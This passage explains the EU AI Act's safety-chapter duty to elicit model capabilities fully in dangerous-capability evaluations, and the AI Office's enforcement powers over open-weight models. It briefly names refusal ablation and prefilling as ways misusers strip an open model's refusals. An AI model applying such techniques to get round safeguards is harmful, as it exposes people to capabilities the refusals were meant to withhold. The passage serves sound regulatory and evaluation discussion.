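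Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to fully assess systemic risks before they put a model on the market, and to use state-of-the-art elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers' elicitation methods must minimise the chance of underestimating the model's capabilities and match what likely misusers could do. The examples in the institute's summary include fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering, but not ablation or prefilling.

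Even so, an evaluator who leaves the refusals of an open-weight model in place is not matching what misusers could do.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An order could make the developer of an open-weight model stop distributing it, but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.
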